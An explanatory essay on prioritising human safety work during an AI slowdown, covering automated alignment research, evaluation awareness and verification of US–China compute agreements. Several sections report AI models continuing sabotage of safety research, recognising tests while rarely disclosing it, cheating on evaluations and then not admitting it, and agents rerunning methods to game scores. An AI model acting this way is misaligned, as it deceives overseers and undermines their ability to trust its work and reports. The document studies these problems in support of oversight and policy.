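Even within a single field, the speedup can change from one month to the next. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives a first-hand account of one team's work on parameter decomposition, an attempt to split the numbers inside a neural network into parts that people can understand. The team had spent most of its time training toy models with many different settings, studying the graphs, thinking about what might be going wrong, and then changing the settings or the training method and trying again. Agents could run a few rounds of this alone while people read a selection of the results and chose directions. It estimates that if AI progress stopped and people spent 6 to 12 months building better tools, this research could go three to five times as fast as it had a year earlier.

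Two months later, the author cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the results were less clear, and more of the job was thinking hard about which variant made sense.

By Amdahl's law, a speedup of three to five would mean that the agents had taken over 67–80% of the work, if their share took no time at all. A speedup of 1.5 to 2 would mean 33–50%. These speedups are one person's impressions, and people have misjudged such gains before. A commenter agreed that researchers waste a great deal of time on routine chores, but doubted that agents could easily take them over.

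The estimate is unusually relevant to a delay because it assumes better tools but no better models, as would be the case if training halted. It also suggests deciding what to do by hand based on the length of the feedback loop rather than the field. For example, agents can do interpretability work on toy models, but interpretability on real models still needs a person most of the time.

### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

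The best evidence for leaving measurable experiments to AI comes from an August 2026 experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models: flattery, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting flaws in a goal, hiding uncertainty, obeying disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in data.

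For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the tests. A method failed outright if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

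A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so it was pointless to specialise in one test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the leading methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw. Methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other situations.

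In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents were compared with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These people had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, which the team then implemented faithfully. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

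The comparison was unfair to the people, who had one attempt each and could not revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues say much the same. The unfairness matters less for planning, though, because AI can repeat attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of one researcher's time, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

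Human guidance did not help either. The 30 runs that started from a human idea had similar results to the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On this kind of task, the additive model seems about right. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and a run without the literature survey closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though a single run is only weak evidence.

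In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This goes further than Anthropic's earlier experiment, reported in *Automated alignment researchers*, in which agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 on a single well-defined task. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

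### Problems without a test

In the August experiment, people chose the ten failures and built and validated the tests. The agents could not have made improvements without a way to measure them. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

Some failures have no test because nobody has thought of them, or because they were too faint in weaker models to seem worth testing. Others are too rare for tests to catch reliably. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a thousand test conversations, but it would happen about a hundred times a day in a system that holds ten million conversations daily.

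Failures that are slow to appear are also harder to study. In 48 hours, one agent has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one trial if the failure appears only after two days of continuous work. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability even when both are automated. They also didn't test whether their gains persist after further training on other tasks.

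Chen and colleagues suggest trying to predict new failures from a model's training, estimating the chance of very rare ones, and building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. AI can help with all of this, but at present people seem better placed to decide whether a strange behaviour deserves a test.

### The argument that serial work is scarce

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would disagree that tests and experiments are the bottleneck. In response to researchers who justify work on AI capabilities by saying that it also helps alignment, he argued that they gain parallel work, which is plentiful, but use up the years needed for serial work.

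He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, which adding people can't speed up. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish those four. If it arrives two years sooner, success is impossible, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done without human effort in exchange.

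Soares thinks that studying how existing models behave can mostly be done in parallel, since many people can make observations at once. Work that needs the right concepts is more serial. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of rebuilding the underlying ideas. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in those concepts but not attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, no matter how many people join the field.

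His argument makes a delay more valuable, because extra researchers can't supply calendar time. In his example, the serial work occupies only four people at a time, so if only one attempt in twenty is on the right track, the field needs 80 people on it. Serial work should therefore start early, but it can't make good use of everyone.

One reply is that fast AI shortens serial work too, provided it can do the steps. Work that takes people 25 years would take six months at 50 times human speed, or almost 17 years at 1.5 times. So the disagreement is mainly about whether AI systems will be able to form new concepts or only work quickly with the ones people give them.

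Alignment also may not need such deep theory. The 25-year figure is an illustration, and Soares draws his examples from mathematics and physics, where the goal is theory. Engineers have made many machines safe by trial and error before anyone fully understood them. Soares could answer that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. That is a good answer for superintelligence but a weaker one for earlier systems.

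### Letting AI take over the research in stages

In the forum essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith argues that people only need to get as far as building an "alignment MVP", an AI system that safely does every intellectual part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also build this less demanding system, and they may be able to build it even if they can't align a superintelligence on their own.

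Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty in automating alignment research, apart from sabotage, is judging the work. He distinguishes tasks with a number to improve, ordinary science with experiments, and conceptual research that people evaluate mostly by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because humanity has a decent record of judging ordinary science. He would then use that empirical research to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to detect sabotage or how behaviour learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

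People can judge research by examining the result or whoever produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because competent physicists wrote it in good faith. People have less evidence of good faith from AI systems, so they must examine the results more closely. Carlsmith also lists more practical ways that automating alignment research could fail. Alignment is a young field with few examples to train on, people may not do the tedious work of setting the systems up, and there may be too little time or money even after the systems are good enough.

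*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a failure that could happen without sabotage. In its scenario, each generation of AI helps assess whether the next one is safe. The assessment could look convincing and still be wrong, because it relies on some judgements that people systematically get wrong, and the AI was trained on human approval to make them.

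Human research also contains errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes no person would make. One of their examples is an agent that names a file in a way that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

Combining evidence from several tests can give false confidence if the tests share an assumption. Suppose ten tests would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that every test misses the model if it is false. The chance of missing the danger is then about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher, although no individual test report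 contains a mistake. Copies of one model are likely to produce evidence of this kind because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

This is a serious objection to letting AI write its own safety assessment, but it doesn't rule out Carlsmith's first stage, in which people can still check experiments. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do these hard-to-judge tasks well, and that both leading approaches have unsolved problems. One approach is to train agents on easier tasks and predict how the skill carries over to harder ones. The other is to break a hard judgement into pieces that people can assess, but this doesn't yet deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions. People could usefully work on both during a delay.

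A version of Soares's concern about time applies to Carlsmith's staged plan, because the stages take calendar time. Carlsmith says that holding capabilities back remains extremely important. The plan works much better during a delay than in a race, because people can repeat an assessment before anyone builds the system being assessed.

### Models that suspect a test

People will want to know whether an AI system does alignment research honestly before they hand the work over to it. Tests so far give some reassurance. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and both refused to help with the research less often than earlier models did. But in tests of whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun, Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6. UK AISI also couldn't rule out that the models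 behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it has become common. In one UK AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from the UK AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

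If a model suspects that it is being tested but behaves as it otherwise would, the test is just as informative. But people usually can't tell whether suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs. If suspicion makes no difference, people can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in such situations. If suspicion does matter and the model was unsuspecting in just 40 of the runs, only those 40 count, and the true rate could be as high as 7%.

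Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test and, where they can, link those signs to a particular choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), they found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection seems fair, since the figure is hard to use without that information.

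Models often don't mention that they have recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A researcher who counted only disclosures would badly underestimate how often models recognize tests.

However, OpenAI found that models that reason more about how others will judge them followed warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). If that holds generally, tests might sometimes make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI still advises making tests as realistic as possible and combining them with observation of real use and searches by other AI agents for bad behaviour.

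An AI that does research can also be unreliable without any hidden aim. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models admitted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone, but it considers such shortcuts especially dangerous where success is hard to check, as in safety research. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran a method to try to get a better score by chance. This cheating was relatively easy to recognise because the experiment had clear rules and a fixed measure, which a conceptual argument about alignment lacks.

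### An order of agendas

The order of priority below is for a typical alignment researcher's next hour of work, assuming a delay of a few years in which existing AI systems stay available.

| Place | Agenda | Assumption behind its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests for failures that nobody measures well, and more realistic tests for the others | AI agents can reduce most failures once a sound test exists |
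| 2 | Oversight of AI systems that do research | AI will do much of the research before people have good reason to trust it |
| 3 | Concepts and theory, especially questions that people could make precise | AI will be slower at forming concepts than at using them, and the delay is long enough to finish something |
| 4 | Reducing failures that already have good tests | AI agents stay available and remain better at trial and error |

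Tests rank slightly ahead of oversight because researchers also need them to find out whether an oversight method works, and because Wehner's scores suggest that unclear feedback most holds back safety research. If there were good evidence that current systems were deliberately withholding their best work or gaming the tests, oversight should come first, because better tests would be of little use until people could get honest work out of the systems.

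Theory ranks third in hours of work, but some people should start on it now because many of its steps have to be done in order. If Soares is right that alignment needs several rounds of new concepts, theory should rank first and warrants a much longer delay. Theory would drop to last if AI systems began to produce concepts that experts found useful. People should keep testing for this, since it would free some of the best researchers for other work.

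Developing training fixes by hand should be researchers' lowest priority. The results are often good, but agents can now try 150 methods for less than it costs to employ one researcher for a day. Researchers should still do a little of this work, because people who have never tried to remove a failure from a model will find it harder to notice when a test for that failure has stopped measuring it.

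## Verifying agreements to slow AI development

A company can slow down alone for as long as its lead allows. A longer delay, such as one long enough for several years of alignment research, needs rival governments to agree, and neither will hold back for long if it suspects the other of secretly training stronger systems. Verification is a candidate for what humans should work on first because a negotiated delay may not begin without it, and because much of the work takes calendar time that fast AI systems can't shorten.

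Weak verification also makes an agreement more disruptive. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a forum post by David (in Somerville), reports that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The same chips can run an old model or train a new one, and without tools to tell which they are doing, a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres reopen, so whether people have any AI help during a delay may depend on them.

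Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harm. They still recommend developing verification now, because without it their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible when a government needed it.

### Five steps

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that neither side could break unnoticed. The plan regulates chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The table divides verification into five steps. Its lags are rough guesses that assume both governments want the system to work, except the one to two years for monitoring equipment, which comes from the plan's summary in *Introducing Plan A*.

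| Step | What exists in 2026 | Lag | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record chip production | Company sales records and export licences | Months to a year for rules and inspectors | Matching the records |
| Locate existing chips | Sales records, trade data, partial maps | Months for most chips, longer for smuggled ones | Searching records and images |
| Move chips to monitored sites | Large data centres without foreign inspectors | A year or more where someone must build | Planning |
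| Inspect what the chips do | Counting, cameras, small prototypes | Almost none for counting, one to two years for equipment | Design and software |
| Detect hidden sites | Satellites, informants, spies | Never finished | Analysing the evidence |

### Recording chip production

Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China are among the few companies able to manufacture them. Under Plan A, factories and buyers would register with their governments and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which still costs about $14 for a month's supply. The comparison is reassuring about paperwork but less so about secrecy, because pharmacies do not have to open their records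 to a rival country.

AI could match invoices with shipments in hours, but governments would still have to pass the rules and train the inspectors. An early start is unusually valuable because the number of chips grows so fast and nobody can go back later to observe a chip leaving the factory. If the number of chips doubled every year, a register opened one year before a deal would cover half of all chips existing on the day of the deal from the factory onwards, and one opened three years before would cover seven-eighths.

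With a complete production record, inspectors can also work out the maximum number of chips that could be hidden, though not where they are. If factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors find 9.85 million, at most 150,000 are hidden. But if operators say they threw away 100,000 of those because they were broken, and nobody witnessed it, inspectors can't tell whether those chips were discarded or hidden. Inspectors therefore need a witnessed record of disposals as well.

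The United States would have the most trouble confirming Chinese production. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's expected capacity for 2026 at 750,000 chips. If a tenth of these never entered the register, China would gain 75,000 undeclared chips in a year. The head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. At that rate, China would need a few years to accumulate enough undeclared chips for one such project.

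### Finding the chips that already exist

The AI Futures Project estimated in July 2026 that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

Those records name the first buyer, but the chips may be resold. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to map how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. An American official cited by Transformer said the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 used Nvidia Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and accessed remotely.

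This is stronger evidence against relying on sales records than against a joint search. The smugglers evaded one government while the other had no reason to stop them. Under a deal, both governments would order owners to declare their chips, and most owners would be glad to keep using them legally. But the estimate also has to hold if China or the United States tries to cheat. Smuggled chips would be the obvious ones to leave undeclared, and China has many more of them than the United States. The 98.5% estimate therefore looks more reliable for the world as a whole than for China.

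*Additional research for Plan A* also reports that substantial uncertainty remains in its analysis and that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects. The team expects further work to improve the estimates a good deal. Much of that work is modelling and searching records, so AI systems could help with it now.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If each country hid 1.5% of its own chips, the hidden American chips would have about 24% as much computing power as China's entire stock. China would therefore have good reason to demand a much stricter limit on hidden chips.

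Plan A's designers calculate that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within about that time. The scenario assumes that the world's computing power at the start of 2029 equals 200 million Nvidia H100 chips. In one branch, a hidden project has the equivalent of 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. The team's more optimistic estimate of the unmonitored share is 0.1%.

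Redwood Research's formula, in which research speed depends on labour and computing power, gives a crude test of these figures. Suppose the leading developer would have used a tenth of the world's chips without a deal. The last two columns show how long a hidden project would need to match one year of that developer's research. In the first of these columns, the hidden project has as much labour as the developer. In the second, AI systems do all the research, so fewer chips also means less labour.

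| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Years with equal labour | Years if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 million | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 7.9 | 100 |

If an intelligence explosion was only a year away when the deal began, a single project with 1.5% of the world's chips might reach one in two to seven years. On these assumptions, "more than a decade" is too optimistic for the first row, but plausible for the others if AI does most of the work. The formula is untested for reductions this large. It also leaves out the need to hide staff and the difficulty of replacing broken chips, both of which would slow a hidden project. A commenter on the plan thought most chips would fail after about five years of use.

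Finding more chips would therefore make a safe delay much longer. Cutting the hidden share from 1.5% to 0.25% would more than double the time in one column and multiply it by six in the other.

### Moving and inspecting the chips

Plan A gathers almost all chips into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may enter. Chips already in very large sites could stay, but the others need buildings with enough power and cooling. xAI planned to have its Colossus 2 site in Memphis fully running twelve months after construction began. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* describes that pace as one that had previously seemed technologically impossible. Most builders would need longer, however good their AI planners were.

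*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that human inspectors could immediately count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips that report their own location would make many of these visits unnecessary, but both governments would have to trust the manufacturer. In 2025, China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). If a government believes that accusation, even wrongly, it won't trust Nvidia's chips to verify an agreement.

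Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to find out that works roughly like this:

1. Devices on every cable into or out of a data centre compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.
2. An auditor later picks some of the fingerprints, and the operator must supply the original data to a sealed facility.
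3. The facility confirms that the data match the fingerprints and examines whether the work followed the rules, for instance by repeating the declared computation and comparing the results.

The auditor needs to repeat only a small sample of the computations. If the facility repeats one in a thousand, an operator who runs 1,000 forbidden computations has a 37% chance of going undetected. With 5,000, the chance falls below 1%. Disguising training on a trillion tokens as ordinary requests of a million tokens each would take about a million requests, so the operator would almost certainly be caught.

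The method works less well if the operator can train inside the data centre and send out nothing suspicious until the end. Designers therefore want to limit how fast racks of chips can exchange data. At 10 megabytes a second, one update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours to send, while ordinary training produces one roughly every ten seconds. But training methods that exchange less data might reduce the slowdown to about tenfold. Designers also want to erase each rack's memory regularly. In an early test, erasing one rack took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

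Measuring electricity use would be simpler but easier to fool. One experimenter asked Claude Fable to train a model so that a plot of the chip's power consumption over time traced the outline of a reclining man. Claude Fable did a decent job while doing real training.

Two governments can verify an agreement without both trusting any single device. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes repeating computations on several different machines that are isolated from outside networks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that a cheater who has to stay hidden can't fail even once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is ten times the gain, a detection chance just above 10% is enough.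 This reasoning fails if a government expects cheating to give it permanent dominance, because there may be no penalty large enough to deter it.

Verification equipment is still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that records traffic and repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data centre and fund government research programmes.

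*Introducing Plan A* puts the technology one to two years away. Its author, Scott Alexander, has recommended grants to groups that are building it. The University of Oxford's 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance* expects verification of data centres to be possible "within a few years" with serious effort. The longer estimate seems safer for planning, because companies will have to install the equipment once it works. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that when AI companies have strong reasons to cheat, audits of how they use their computing power would need extra safeguards to limit the error to about 6%.

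AI may speed up the mathematical part of this work most. A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove that a declared model produced an output without revealing the model. In one small experiment, generating the proof took over a million times as long as generating the output. If auditors demanded a proof for only one token in a billion, the proofs would take about 0.1% of the computing power. But specialists point out that each proof must also cover the text before the token, which could multiply the computation by another ten thousand. People can leave much of the work of reducing this computation to AI agents, because success is easy to measure.

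### Searching for hidden sites

Very large data centres are difficult to hide from satellites. Epoch AI used images and building permits to map thirteen of the largest American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 megawatts can escape notice and add up to a lot. Based on PurePC's capacity figure for a planned Microsoft site, 100 megawatts could power the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, so the hidden project with 500,000 would fit into four such sites.

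Satellites can't show what a building is used for, so governments would combine several methods. Published lists of these methods differ mainly in how they sort them. One list sorts ten methods into three groups. A country can use the first group alone, even before any treaty exists. This group includes satellites, whistleblowers and energy monitoring. The second group requires access to the other country's sites, and the third requires agreement about the hardware. Another list has six layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own.

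If six independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a violation, only one violation in 64 would escape them all. But several of the methods work only on declared chips, so fewer than six can help expose a hidden site whose chips were never registered.

The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely it is to be discovered. If spies and informants have a 10% chance of exposing it each year, the project has a 35% chance of staying secret for ten years. If they have a 20% chance each year, that falls to 11%. AI can quickly translate documents and compare satellite images, but detection through informants depends on someone deciding to come forward.

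### An off switch and a complete halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the world to build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, before everyone agrees on when to use it. This could lead to a halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have good reason to believe that continuing would not be catastrophic. The institute accepts that a halt would give up useful AI and the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but it thinks racing is worse.

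Plan A also has an off switch, since its chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them. Unless one does, training of new systems continues under a limit that rises over time, so auditors must be able to examine the work itself. If a halt switches the chips off, auditors mostly need to confirm that the chips are off. A halt is therefore easier to verify and quicker to start, but it leaves people with little or no AI help during the delay.

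A commenter on Plan A would go further and destroy many of the chips, the chip factories and the machines used in those factories. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement would not immediately restart the race. The AI Futures Project thinks this may be as good as its own plan. It worries most that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of monitored AI, could gain a large advantage in a world without it. The commenter replied that such a project would also be much easier to notice in a world without monitored AI, because its owners would have to build robots and factories from nothing.

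### Publishing frontier research

Closer inspection exposes more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

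The same conflict affects the sealed facility that repeats AI computations. If engineers can limit its leaks to one kilobit a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a one-page description of a new training method would take 24 seconds.

Plan A largely avoids this problem by making the methods public, which would leave auditors much less to steal. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers would stay private. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) lists the intended benefits as faster safety research, exposure of dangerous practices and hidden biases, and easier enforcement.

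The leading companies would lose the most, since their rivals could copy years of expensive work. The United States would lose much of its lead, and if the deal collapsed, dozens of developers might be able to build superintelligence instead of one or two. Hidden projects could also read all the disclosed work. The plan is meant to limit this by getting most of its progress from more chips, which hidden projects lack, and as little as possible from new methods.

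Publication might also reduce the incentive to invent new methods, since inventors could not keep them to themselves. But being first would still be an advantage, and researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has reportedly accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. One critic doubts that regulators could achieve this. He imagines an American agency with 200 staff trying to find out whether an Indian company has left something important out of a paper, while rivals copy the method. An agency that can at most double each year would need at least three years to grow from 200 people to 1,600.

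Another critic wants the opposite policy, which would restrict research to people with security clearances and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. That would keep a dangerous discovery from most of the world, but not from the two governments best able to run a secret project. Publication seems better if chips remain the main limit on what a cheater can do. But if someone found a way to build superintelligence with a few thousand chips, publishing it would be a disaster, and the agreement would need a way to prevent that.

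### Leaving the equipment to later AI systems

Much of this work is engineering, so one option is to wait and let much faster AI systems design the equipment. Suppose the design would take people one year, and manufacture, installation and testing by both governments would then take two more. Suppose also that in two years AI will do the design 50 times faster.

Starting everything now: 1 + 2 = 3 years

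Waiting for AI: 2 + 1/50 + 2 = 4.02 years

Waiting for the AI designer delays the system by a year, but some of the slow work doesn't depend on the design. If people spent the wait training inspectors, preparing buildings and negotiating access, and this shortened the later work from two years to one, the system would be ready after 3.02 years. The objection therefore mostly holds for the design, but not for this other preparation. If the AI designer arrived two years later than expected, though, the system would take 5.02 years, and an opportunity for a treaty might have passed.

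Building trust may be the slowest part. Chinese and American engineers would have good reason to suspect a device designed by the other country's AI systems. Each side would want to take samples apart, attack them and watch them run in real data centres. AI can help look for flaws, but each government would insist on using its own systems and people, and those people would need time to become confident in the results.

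Chips also change quickly, so equipment built for today's racks may not fit those of 2029. That is a good reason not to manufacture thousands of units yet. A few working pilots would still let both countries' engineers look for weaknesses, and chip registers and trained inspectors would be useful whichever design the countries eventually chose.

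## Institutions, office-holders and public understanding

Even with working equipment, a treaty on AI could not start until governments had negotiated it, legislatures had ratified it, and somebody had hired and trained the people to run it. Much of this work consists of people making up their minds, which AI systems can help them do but can't do for them. That makes institutional work a strong candidate for human time before the speedup.

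### How long earlier agreements took

The four agreements in the table give some idea of the calendar time involved. Each total runs from the start of serious work on a text to the day the agreement came into force.

| Agreement | Work began | Signed | In force | Total | After signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter | Early 1942 | June 1945 | October 1945 | 3.8 years | 4 months |
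| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 years | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years | 51 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 years | 15 months |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates Ireland's proposal for a United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to October 1958, almost seven years before the United States submitted its first draft treaty. Chemical weapons were on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference from August 1968, but the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* dates the working group on them to March 1980. Counted from the earlier dates, the two treaties took 11 years and nearly 29 years.

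The quick agreement on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, followed years of earlier negotiation. The United Nations started work on a broader ozone convention in 1981, and the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* describes years of difficult talks before governments concluded it in 1985. By the first round of talks on the protocol, every regional bloc accepted that new controls were necessary, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*, but they still disagreed about how strict the controls should be and how soon they should start. Dozens of countries signed the protocol nine months after formal talks began, as the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) points out.

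All four agreements also succeeded, so the table makes treaties look easier than they are. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

Even if AI had cut all the work before signing to a single day, the Montreal Protocol would still have taken another 15 months to come into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years. Some of the convention's wait was deliberate. It came into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, according to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

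### Drafting and consent

An AI instance generating 750 tokens a second could write the roughly 9,000 words of the United Nations Charter in well under a minute. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, describes how a US State Department committee met 45 times over nine months in 1942 and 1943 to produce a preliminary draft. By the end of 1943, the draft had all the basic parts of the Charter, including a council in which the great powers had a veto. Countries signed the Charter 18 months later.

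While the United States and its allies were fighting a war in those months, American officials also spent much of their time winning consent. The Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War, so President Roosevelt brought Republicans into the early planning to avoid a repeat. The State Department then ran its first large publicity campaign, sending the text of the draft proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The share of Americans who had heard of the proposals rose from 43% in December 1944 to 60% in March 1945.

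Van der Merwe and Hadshar spent only 20 hours on their research and call their conclusions tentative. People who have heard of a proposal may also understand little of it. Still, the poll suggests that a government can raise public awareness within months if it works at it, at least when people have just seen the alternative in a world war.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already drafted a proposed AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so drafting isn't what holds one up today either. They think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

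AI might speed up the bargaining as well as the drafting. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could give its secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed deal, and forget everything else. They could find a deal that human negotiators would miss because neither side dares to say what it would accept. But each government would first have to trust the delegates with its secrets, then persuade its legislature to accept terms nobody had watched being negotiated.

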